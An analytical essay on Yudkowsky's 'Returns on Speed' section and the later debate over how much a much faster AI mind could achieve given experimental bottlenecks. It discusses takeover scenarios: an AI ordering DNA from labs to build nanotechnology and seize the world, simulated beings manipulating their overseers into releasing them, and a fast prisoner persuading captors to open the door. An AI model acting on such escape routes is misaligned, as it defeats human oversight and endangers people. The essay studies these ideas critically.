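# "Returns on Speed": what a millionfold-faster mind could achieve, in Yudkowsky's Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics and later debate

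## Time as a resource: what the report means by speed

"Returns on Speed" is section 3.3 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Over the section's seven pages, Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, considers what a mind would gain by thinking faster and how much of that gain it would lose waiting for experiments and machinery.

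This report concerns the intelligence explosion, a hypothesis that the British statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter successor, which could build a smarter one still. Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Someone, perhaps the machine itself, spends resources on a bigger, faster or better-designed mind, which does more cognitive work and can put some of it into the next improvement. Intelligence climbs steeply if each round yields more than enough to produce the next, and the process dies out if it yields less.

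To illustrate the threshold, Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In the first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and neutron output doubled every two minutes. Nobody has a comparable measurement for minds. In *New report*, the post announcing the work on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky described the 40,000-word report as some initial steps towards the question. Speed has its own section because faster thought and more thought may not be interchangeable.

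### Discoveries that have to come in order

Yudkowsky starts by noting that people in the early twenty-first century can do things that nobody in the eleventh century even imagined. He considers the time in between a far more obvious explanation than natural selection, though he accepts as a small caveat the economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that selection for conscientiousness played some part in the Industrial Revolution.

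Time here is an economic resource, which Yudkowsky defines as "the ability for events to happen one after another". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed someone to have already discovered electricity and told them about it. Yudkowsky's more descriptive name for it is "serial causal depth", meaning the number of events that can happen in a chain, each depending on the last. A thousand laboratories that each make one unrelated discovery in the same year produce a great deal of knowledge with a depth of only one, while a single laboratory that makes ten discoveries, each needing the one before, reaches a depth of ten.

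In this report, "speed" means serial speed, which is the number of steps of thought, each depending on the one before, that a mind completes per unit of outside time, relative to a human. Parallel labour means adding more minds that work at the same time. They can explore more possibilities at once, but they don't complete a sequence of dependent steps any faster.

The software industry has a saying about work that extra people can't speed up: "Nine women can't birth a baby in one month." Yudkowsky's industrial example is less clear-cut. Intel, the chipmaker, had not doubled its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. Research and development already took around 17% of its sales, so doubling would have hurt, but Yudkowsky thinks it was possible. He infers that Intel expected its largest future returns from discoveries that could only come after its current ones.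 If every worthwhile discovery had been one step away, twice as many researchers would have reached them all in half the time. Intel would also have been planning to wind down its research after one more generation, because there would have been nothing left to find.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may rationally wait because it expects to build on discoveries from outside the company. Yudkowsky put this explanation in a footnote and did not answer it. Under Shulman's explanation, discoveries still have to come in order, but some of them happen outside Intel. If the next chip depends on a result from a supplier or a university, faster thinking by Intel's own staff would shorten the wait very little unless the people outside sped up too. Cost could also explain the wait, since a company might decline to spend 34% of its sales on research even if doing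 so would halve the interval between chips. The example establishes that Intel did not think the extra parallel labour was worth buying, but not the reason.

The comparison of centuries has a similar weakness, because the world's population has also grown greatly since the eleventh century. In the report's next section, on population, Yudkowsky argues that science scales much better with time than with the number of scientists. That number grew vastly in the twentieth century, yet in his judgement the years from 1970 to 2010 brought no more relative change than those from 1930 to 1970. Yudkowsky admits that he is an outsider to most of the fields he is judging.

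One would expect this pattern if discoveries have to come in sequence, if problems get harder about as fast as fields add staff, or if scientific institutions waste most of the people they add. Yudkowsky finds the last explanation the most plausible. This fits a little awkwardly with the argument from history, because the more bureaucracy is to blame, the less one can infer about any natural order among discoveries from the disappointing record of extra scientists. I think the basic point survives in a weaker form, which is that some discoveries plainly depend on earlier ones. How much of the slowness of science comes from this dependence remains an open question.

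### Counting the steps

Yudkowsky uses the "hundred-step rule" to limit how many sequential steps a single brain can perform in a short time. He credits the rule to a 1982 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. Human neurons fire around a hundred times per second, so anything a person does more or less immediately can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Feldman (1986) reached the same figure from reaction times in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*. People respond within a few hundred milliseconds on a wide range of tasks, which is about a hundred times as long as one neuron takes to switch.

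Feldman used the rule to eliminate theories of the brain. A conventional computer fetches and interprets stored instructions one after another, and one built from neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude, so the brain must get its results by doing an enormous number of things in parallel. Yudkowsky uses the rule to show what a brain cannot do. The visual cortex has billions of neurons, so it may well perform billions of computational steps when someone recognises a face, but it cannot perform a billion steps that each depend on the one before. Only computers carry out sequences that long. Even a million sequential manufacturing steps would make a product far too slow and expensive to produce.

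If humans had talked without a pause for 150,000 years (about 4.7 × 10¹² seconds), with one utterance every five seconds and each a reply to the last, the conversation would run to a little under 10¹² utterances. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could run about 10¹⁴ programmable events in sequence in a day and about 10¹⁶ in a year, or very roughly a billion per second. At that rate, it would take about a quarter of an hour to run as many events as the conversation has utterances. Yudkowsky also estimates that perhaps 10⁸ or 10¹¹ generations separate a living person from the first complex animals, some 550 million years ago. Even at the larger number, the processor would take only about a minute and a half to run one event for each generation.

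These ratios compare very different things, since a thinking person produces an utterance, while a processor event may be a single multiplication. Yudkowsky concedes that this "is a rather simple event" and that a chip with six cores can do at most six such things at once.

The hundred-step rule gives a fairer count. Five seconds of human thought allow about 500 neural steps in sequence, so the 150,000-year conversation takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ sequential neural steps, and the processor would need only about five days to match it. But this count still overstates the processor's advantage, because a single neural step can include many operations at once. Feldman estimated that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with around 10⁴ connections each, and very many of them can be active in the same hundredth of a second.

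Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, examined about two moves per second yet played competitively against IBM's Deep Blue, which searched through positions at enormous speed. Yudkowsky cites the match as evidence that a brain can apply a great deal of parallel computation to a problem even though it performs few steps in sequence. So the processor's 10¹⁴ events measure the number of sequential steps available for a chain of thought. How much thinking they allow depends on how many processor steps a thought takes, and the conversation example gives no figure for that.

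### Where the millionfold figure comes from

The claim that a machine might think a million times faster than a person comes from companion writings. One is *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from the physical limits of nerve cells. The fastest observed neurons fire 1,000 times per second, ten times the rate behind the hundred-step rule. The fastest axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at 150 metres per second. Light travels at about 300 million metres per second, two million times as fast.

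Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, without shrinking it or rewriting its software. Its wiring would be the same, but its signals would travel at a good fraction of the speed of light and its parts would switch a million times as often as the fastest neurons. Those neurons fire 1,000 times per second, so the parts would switch a billion times per second, an ordinary rate for a computer chip. Most of this passage, including the numbers, had appeared earlier in a chapter Yudkowsky wrote alone, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008).

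A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human's would do a year of thinking in a little over 31 seconds of outside time. A thousand years of thinking would take about 31,600 seconds, or 8.8 hours. The chapter gives "eight and a half hours", which is slightly low because of rounding.

A "year of thinking" is a year of subjective time, which is measured by how much thinking a mind has done. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain the idea with an upload, a hypothetical computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain in detail. If the program ran a thousand times faster than the original brain and watched the world through a video camera, the world would appear to move a thousand times slower. One second on the clock would be about 17 minutes for the upload, so it could finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while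 a dropped coffee mug fell.

Subjective time in this sense differs from a person's impression of how fast time is passing. Someone on a stimulant may feel that more time has passed than really has, but their brain's basic operations are probably running at about their usual rate. The upload, by contrast, has actually done 17 minutes' worth of thinking. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were interested in the ethical questions this raises, such as whether a four-year prison sentence should mean four years on the clock or four subjective years, which a fast enough upload might serve in a couple of days. The same distinction between clock time and subjective time matters in every argument about fast minds and slow laboratories.

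A physical limit is not a forecast, and Yudkowsky has since used a much smaller number. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, gives a factor of 10,000 for existing hardware. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while even fast neurons spike about a hundred times per second, so the raw ratio is at least ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that matching the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. They consider this allowance generous, but say it covers only the information a spike passes on, not the computation that decides whether the neuron fires, and is not an estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron would need.

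Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) estimates a far smaller speed advantage for real AI systems. A graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, but no useful piece of a language model's work finishes in one tick. Such a model runs on matrix multiplications, and an efficient one took at least 100 microseconds on the chips of the time. A typical large model needed about 200 of them in sequence to produce one token, a word or part of a word. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second, not far above human reading speed. The same hardware could serve many users in parallel, but this doesn't speed up any one chain of thought. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than humans.

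In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips replied that a model could run one or two million times faster than a brain if every connection had its own dedicated circuit. The engineer estimated that doing this for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one leading AI chip contains. Another participant doubted that signals could cross such a large area quickly enough. Neither had a design to test, so one can conclude at most that the gap between 50 tokens per second and the physical limit depends partly on how much people are willing to pay.

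Section 3.3 does not depend on any of these factors or assume a fixed speedup. Yudkowsky expects "some sort of incredibly fast thinking" to arrive at some point because processors are already so fast in series, but he says it is hard to guess at what stage. He also doubts that an intelligence explosion will depend on ever-faster hardware to keep going. He comes closest to giving a number in footnote 70, where he jokes about an AI that has taken over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait "twenty thousand subjective years" for its custom-ordered proteins. Twenty thousand years in four days would be a speedup of about 1.8 million, but Yudkowsky probably did not work it out that way. In the 2008 chapter, a week at a millionfold speedup comes to 19,500 subjective years, and he seems to have rounded that figure up and used it for four days instead of a week.

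## Yudkowsky's view: fast thinkers would wait, but not for long

An AI that waits twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins is still limited by the pace of the outside world. In section 3.3, Yudkowsky considers two objections to the common idea that strong AIs would think fast because computers are fast, and would therefore soon acquire the science and technology of a much older civilisation.

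One objection, which Yudkowsky had heard mostly from friends, is that the first sufficiently advanced AI may be slow. If it already used a large share of the world's computing power, nobody could speed it up without waiting for better chips. Yudkowsky expected AI to depend more on algorithms than on hardware, but he could not rule out that some large organisation would use huge amounts of hardware from the start, as the leading AI companies have since done. Such an AI would still do some things quickly, such as arithmetic, even if its thinking overall was slower than a person's.

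Yudkowsky replies that the worse an AI's algorithms are, the more it stands to gain from improving them. Suppose an AI fills a data centre and thinks at a tenth of human speed. An algorithm that does the same thinking with a thousandth of the computation could bring it to a hundred times human speed on the same machines. If the steps have to run in order and nobody can shorten the sequence, the machines could instead run a thousand copies. Deliberately building a slow AI on vast amounts of hardware may therefore give people little time to react, because the hardware is already there when the algorithms improve. But this holds only if the original algorithms are wasteful. Thinking well might require that much computation, in which case rewriting the AI would gain little. Yudkowsky says he is "generally uncertain about this point".

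### Telescopes, theorems and laboratories that close at night

The other objection is that fast thought may be useless without fast sensors and fast hands. Yudkowsky accepts that instruments and robots have improved more slowly than computers. If both trends continued, fast-thinking researchers would be left waiting for clumsy robotic hands to carry out their experiments, a problem known as the sensorimotor bottleneck.

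Particle physicists already wait for accelerators, and many astronomers wait for space telescopes. Yudkowsky remarks that doubling the speed of every astronomer would probably just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million on just the plan for its next collider, according to the *Nautilus* article *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*. Faster minds might have shortened the planning, which is largely thought and negotiation, but they would not do much to speed up digging the tunnel.

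Theoretical mathematics, in which AI systems settled a run of famous open problems in 2026, is at the opposite extreme. In 2013 it was limited only by how fast mathematicians could think. Yudkowsky wonders whether it has advanced at about the same pace as other human pursuits, or whether no other human achievement is as deep as Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He leaves the question open. If mathematicians, who don't have to wait for instruments, have advanced no faster than chemists, then either mathematics is harder or waiting has not slowed chemists much.

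Yudkowsky's main counterargument is that a rational investor would put money into faster instruments once instruments became the limiting factor. Until now there has been little reason to build instruments that outpace human thought, because nobody can buy a faster brain for a researcher. He argues that most areas of research today are limited by thinking rather than by instruments, since most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep. The exceptions are fields such as astronomy and particle physics, where every minute of machine time is scheduled.

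This is good evidence about researchers who think at human speed, but not about minds a million times faster. A laboratory that opens for eight hours a day could get three times as much use out of its equipment by running 24 hours. An instrument in use 10% of the time can be used at most ten times as much, so a mind a million times faster than a human gets no more use out of it than a mind ten times faster, unless someone builds more or faster instruments. Extra instruments help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

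Even the tenfold gain may be an overestimate. Researchers do manual work as well as think, so a laboratory may close because nobody is there to move the samples. Some experiments also continue after the laboratory closes, since cell cultures keep growing overnight.

### Delayed neutrons and mail-order proteins

Yudkowsky does not claim that investment would solve the problem quickly. Building new sensors and manipulators takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, and he suggests they might act like the "delayed neutrons" in a nuclear reactor.

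The Chicago reactor's k was just above 1 only because 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed neutrons and could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. In an intelligence explosion, software improvements correspond to the prompt neutrons and new instruments to the delayed ones. If better software can't keep the process going by itself, then however fast the AI thinks, the pace depends on how long it takes to build instruments.

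Yudkowsky thinks proteins may give a fast AI a way to shorten the wait. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. If an AI could predict these shapes purely by thinking, it could design proteins to work as tiny machines. In the scenario near the start of his report, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround. It uses the resulting proteins to build an improved ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and soon has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. It can then make much faster processors.

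At a millionfold speedup, a 72-hour wait for an order lasts about 8,200 subjective years. The calendar time a plan takes depends on how many orders must be placed in sequence. A plan that works after two rounds takes less than a week, while one that needs a hundred rounds, each based on the results of the one before, takes about ten months even if the AI does all its thinking instantly. Yudkowsky says that once an AI had solved protein structure, nanotechnology would be liable to follow "very soon thereafter", but he doesn't estimate the number of rounds.

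### A civilisation in a box

Much of Yudkowsky's confidence comes from how he imagines the waiting mind. He compares it to a fast human civilisation in a box with slow Internet access, rather than a "poor blind spirit in a locked box". It would infer all it could from incoming data and use its few opportunities to act to gain faster ways of acting. A superintelligence dropped into the thirteenth century with no knowledge of physics or chemistry might need a while to make advanced tools, but Yudkowsky thinks such a delay is less plausible in a world that already has protein synthesis, cameras that work in trillionths of a second and vast amounts of collected data.

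He had told this as a story in *That Alien Message* (2008), which section 3.3 links to. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one per second, and spell out a binary message. It stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, and scientists have ten years to study it before the next instalment. They work out that the messages are pictures of a world with different physics, and later that their own universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computer. The senders are slow and not very bright. Humanity persuades them to grant Internet access, takes about a century to solve the senders' equivalent of protein folding, and pays a dupe to mix the contents of some vials that come in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into nanomachines. By then, three days have passed for the senders since they began speaking to humanity, and half a billion years have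 passed for the humans.

Those figures imply a speedup of about 60 billion. A mind with a millionfold advantage would have 8,200 years in the same three days. It would still finish the century of work on proteins in 53 minutes of outside time.

The story's best-known claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In principle, each bit of data can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and Yudkowsky thinks human scientists come nowhere near that limit.

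A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. A video would show the apples falling side by side, not towards each other. To a viewer who knew nothing of the Earth, this would seem to be evidence against Newton's law that masses attract. The video could also look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal concludes that a superintelligence with the same information as people could discover the laws of physics far faster than they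 did, but not without the experiments.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky wrote that relativity would be "under direct consideration", perhaps ranked behind Newton's theory, and titotal admits that this could mean merely inventing the equations. Inventing a theory takes much less data than finding out whether it is true, as Yudkowsky's own story illustrates. After the first message, two theories survive years of scrutiny by the best minds on Earth. One treats the picture as a view of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a kind of computer program. Thinking has narrowed the field to these two, but ten more years of it cannot decide between them. The second message settles the matter within 128 bits, or about two minutes of new data.

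Yudkowsky touches on the same difficulty in a footnote in section 3.3, where he notes that in some basic models in computer science, a learner that can ask its own questions may learn at a fundamentally different rate from one that can only study answers to other people's questions. He adds that humans are nonetheless "overwhelmingly inefficient" at using the evidence they have. How long a fast mind would wait depends on whether the existing data contain the answers it needs.

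### The verdict of 2013

Yudkowsky concludes that faster hardware will probably not be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, a reversal of his earlier view. At seventeen he asked what would happen to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing speeds, once computers were doing the research. By 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more, and he thought an AI would spread onto existing machines rather than wait for a new chip factory. The serial speed of processors had also barely risen since 2004.

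Yudkowsky finds it "extremely plausible" that an AI designed by humans would at first need far more sequential steps per thought than necessary. Removing the extra steps could make it think enormously faster on the same hardware, and the speedup might come gradually or all at once. He also finds it very plausible that such an AI would think faster than it could observe or act, at least until it had nanotechnology. He expects it to spend time waiting, but says the total wait "may not seem very large from outside".

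He then asks two questions that matter for policy. When, if ever, could an AI produce the kind of new technology that civilisations seem to need time to invent, and how quickly could it do so? And when would events move faster than people can respond? He allows governments, which have great power, weeks or months to respond, and individuals, who have much less, minutes or seconds.

The second question is serious even at speedups below a million. At 10,000 times human speed, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares gave in 2025, an AI does a week's thinking in about a minute. If its plan needed only two 72-hour deliveries, the AI would finish before a government that takes weeks to react. If the plan needed a hundred deliveries in sequence, the government would have most of a year to respond if it noticed what was happening.

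### AlphaFold and the missing nanofactory

The protein part of the argument has since been partly tested. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaFold 2, which largely solved the problem of predicting the shape of a single protein chain from its sequence. Yudkowsky took this as vindication. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he recalled critics who had asked how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without "planet-sized supercomputers", and wrote that people raised this objection less often after AlphaFold 2.

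He was right about that, but the result is weaker support for the idea that thought can replace experiment. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) points out that these tools depended on decades of laborious laboratory work to determine the shapes of real proteins. AlphaFold learned from those shapes, which are roughly what Yudkowsky had in mind when he mentioned pregathered data, and did not derive its predictions from the laws of physics. Now that the tools exist, anyone with a computer can estimate a protein's shape and explore what it might do without a costly experiment. Proteins that sit in cell membranes are still hard to predict, and so are changes of shape, which is a problem for anyone designing a machine with moving parts.

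Predicting the shape of a given chain is also a different task from finding a chain that will do a given job. Protein designers have made great progress on finding such chains, and David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But designers still make their candidates in the laboratory to find out which ones work.

Molecular nanotechnology has not followed AlphaFold. Epoch AI, an AI research group, still treated it as a future technology in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), alongside spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was talking about what a superintelligence would do next, and AlphaFold is a specialised tool. But predicting protein structure was a less informative milestone than he expected. In 2013 he placed it near the end of an AI's self-improvement, and a narrow system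 reached it without an intelligence explosion.

titotal examined the remaining steps in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a response to the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, where proteins mixed in a beaker form a first tiny factory, which builds tougher machines out of diamond-like material. A group of researchers had set out in the early 2000s to make such a factory and hoped to finish three of its four stages by 2023. Nearly all of them were theorists. One of their designs was a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leaves them there. In their first simulations the best version failed four times out of five, and in a later, more detailed simulation it worked every time.

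No experiment settled which was right. The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the surface in question, so the team could not have checked whether an atom had landed in the right place. titotal guesses that this kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible.

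That estimate is for human researchers, and titotal's discussion of how AI might speed them up sets aside an intelligence explosion, the case Yudkowsky cares about. But titotal adds a few reasons to doubt that a super-advanced AI would get around the problem. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and somebody still has to order the parts and prepare the samples. A reader replied under the post that days or weeks are not long for a patient AI. That is true, but the total wait again depends on how many of these calculations have to run one after another.

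Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes will assemble almost any protein they receive instructions for. So tiny self-copying factories are certainly possible, and titotal also finds DNA-based nanotechnology promising. But algae don't show how long a designer would need to produce something better. Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a given number of AIs, with a given ability and speed, would take to build a particular technology.

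### Thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about experiments in another supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They concede that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, most of which is the hour in the shop.

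They think research would hold up a fast mind less than shopping would, because thought can reduce the need for tests. A clever enough researcher may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or may run many quick, unreliable tests at once in place of a slow, reliable one. An AI could order a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one at a time. It could also skip a test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Engineers did something like this in 1977 with a GPS test satellite, whose clock had a correction for relativity that they could switch on after launch and left off for about the first 20 days.

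Their main historical example is Einstein. They say that general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, until the solar eclipse of 1919, and that the wait held up no real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. The dates are slightly off, since Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, and eight years before the eclipse he had only an earlier version, which predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the figure by further thought, before anyone had a usable eclipse photograph, so the example supports their case better than their own account of it does. But Einstein could do without a new experiment because the right observations happened to exist already. As titotal had pointed out two years earlier, the theory still needed the data on Mercury, which astronomers had gathered with precise instruments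 over a very long time.

The Human Genome Project is their example of people working on a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. This fits Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that people put effort into whatever is scarce. It also fits the delayed-neutron analogy, since the better equipment took most of the thirteen years to arrive. How much time a faster mind would have saved depends on how much of the project was spent thinking rather than building and testing.

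## The view that speed alone can make a superintelligence

The AI in Yudkowsky's examples is clever as well as fast, and he expected less from speed alone. Earlier in the 2013 report he wrote that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences", and remarked that Earth's dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons. The third chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats a human mind on fast hardware as the easiest kind of superintelligence to understand.

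Part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields, and a mind could do that by finishing in a day what takes other people a lifetime. He defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but "much faster". By "much" he means several orders of magnitude, and he trusts the reader to interpret it sensibly. The rest of the disagreement is about how much such a mind would achieve.

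### A falling teacup

Bostrom's example is an emulated human brain, which he and Yudkowsky had earlier called an upload. Running at 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed is about four and a half subjective years, so the thesis is realistic, at least in a subject that needs no laboratory. For a millionfold speedup, he gives the same figure as in his chapter with Yudkowsky, a thousand years of thought in about a working day.

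In Bostrom's illustration, an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human mind watches a friend drop a teacup. The cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours, while the emulation orders a replacement, reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap. A cup actually takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be an hour and a quarter for the emulation. If the replacement took two days to arrive, the emulation would wait 55 subjective years for it.

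Bostrom therefore expects a fast mind to prefer digital work and virtual surroundings. If it had to handle physical objects, it could use very small manipulators, because small things tend to move back and forth faster than large ones, roughly in inverse proportion to their length. By that rule, an arm fast enough for a mind sped up a millionfold would be a million times shorter than a human arm, about the length of a bacterium.

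Fast minds would also want to live close together to reduce communication delays. Light is about a million times faster than a jet plane, so if a mind running a million times faster than a human's sent itself to the other side of the world as data, the trip would seem about as long as the flight does to a person. On a phone call, even at the speed of light, each message would take 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is more than 18 subjective hours, and the reply would take as long again. Between two computers 30 metres apart, the delay would feel like a tenth of a second.

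### More minds and better minds

Bostrom describes two other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

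A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. No example exists yet, so Bostrom illustrates the idea with animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. He concludes that people owe much of their success to the way their brains are built, which an elephant would not gain from speed or organisation.

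Bostrom compares the three forms by their "direct reach", the problems each could solve as it stands. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must happen in order, and having many minds helps most with problems that divide into separate parts. Quality is "in some vague sense" the most capable, because some problems may be too deep for ordinary minds at any speed and in any quantity. He doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could match Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. A fast mind would have a better chance than the hacks because it would be a single author with plenty of time, but it would still need Proust's talent.

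### Faster researchers, faster computers

A fast mind could also work on improving the computers it runs on. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985, and the philosopher David Chalmers calls the result a "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010). The best-known version comes from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which Marcus Hutter quotes at length in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012).

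Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs as able as human engineers take over the work. Speed then doubles every two years of the AIs' own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Each interval is half of the time left before the four-year mark, so the a series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 4, and speed would be infinite after four years.

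Hutter and Chalmers both expect the laws of physics to prevent infinite speed, but a millionfold speedup needs only twenty doublings. At two subjective years per doubling, the AIs would reach it after forty subjective years of engineering, two minutes before the four years were up. The twentieth doubling would also last two minutes. Somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time, so the argument works only if making chips consists entirely of thinking.

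Yudkowsky rejected the scenario as a forecast within two years. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), a mailing-list reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He said nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence rather than speed. He had meant it as a minimum case, to illustrate what happens once researchers' speed depends on the results of their own research. In 2013 he gave other reasons, better algorithms and the slowness of chip factories.

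### Would a fast dog have human insights?

Hutter, an AI researcher, argues that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of simulated minds. If the minds and their simulated surroundings speed up together, the minds notice only that the world outside appears to slow down. People outside see activity too fast to follow, which eventually looks like noise to them.

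If only one mind speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation but makes fewer observations per subjective hour, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from a fixed amount of information. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, a player who already knows the perfect strategy gains nothing from thinking a million times faster. Hutter still sees some connection between speed and intelligence, because many programs find better answers with more computing time. An observer with an ordinary clock would therefore see a faster mind make more intelligent decisions.

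In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge questioned whether speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a later objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that no increase in a dog's thinking speed would enable it to beat a decent human at chess.

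Vinge called a human-level mind running fast "weak superhumanity", but he thought it could still be dangerous. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who thought a million times slower. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the captors. Vinge was sure that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would find a way to talk the captors into opening the door.

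The dog example applies to Bostrom's definition only by analogy, because that definition starts from a human intellect. Some insights may be as far beyond people as chess is beyond dogs, and a fast human could spend a thousand years without reaching them. Yudkowsky gives a human example in the 2013 report. Some people probably cannot understand linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, step by step, and would still not understand linear algebra.

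The simulated von Neumann would get the right answers, though, so in principle time can substitute for talent. Hutter cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the upper figure, a person who did one operation per second would need 317 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. A millionfold speedup would cut this to 317 years, but it would still be much better to build a computer.

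Bostrom answers similarly, distinguishing a system's direct reach from its "indirect reach", which includes whatever it could achieve by first building something more capable. Each of his three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. A sped-up human who could not have some insight might spend a few subjective centuries designing a mind that could, but a sped-up dog would never begin. Vinge had also allowed for redesign, adding that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

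Bostrom puts present-day humanity in the same class, assuming that people can eventually create some form of superintelligence. His answer to the dog example depends on this assumption. A fast human would soon design a smarter mind if humans are able to design one at all, but speed wouldn't help if the design required an insight that no human can have.

### Why speed beats numbers

MegaEarth and a millionfold speedup would both supply a million times as much thinking per year, but they would not produce the same amount of progress. Economists often model research with a formula to which one can add a term for speed:

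growth rate of A = constant × s × N^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and its growth rate is its yearly percentage increase. N is the number of researchers and s is their speed. The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, for instance because people duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

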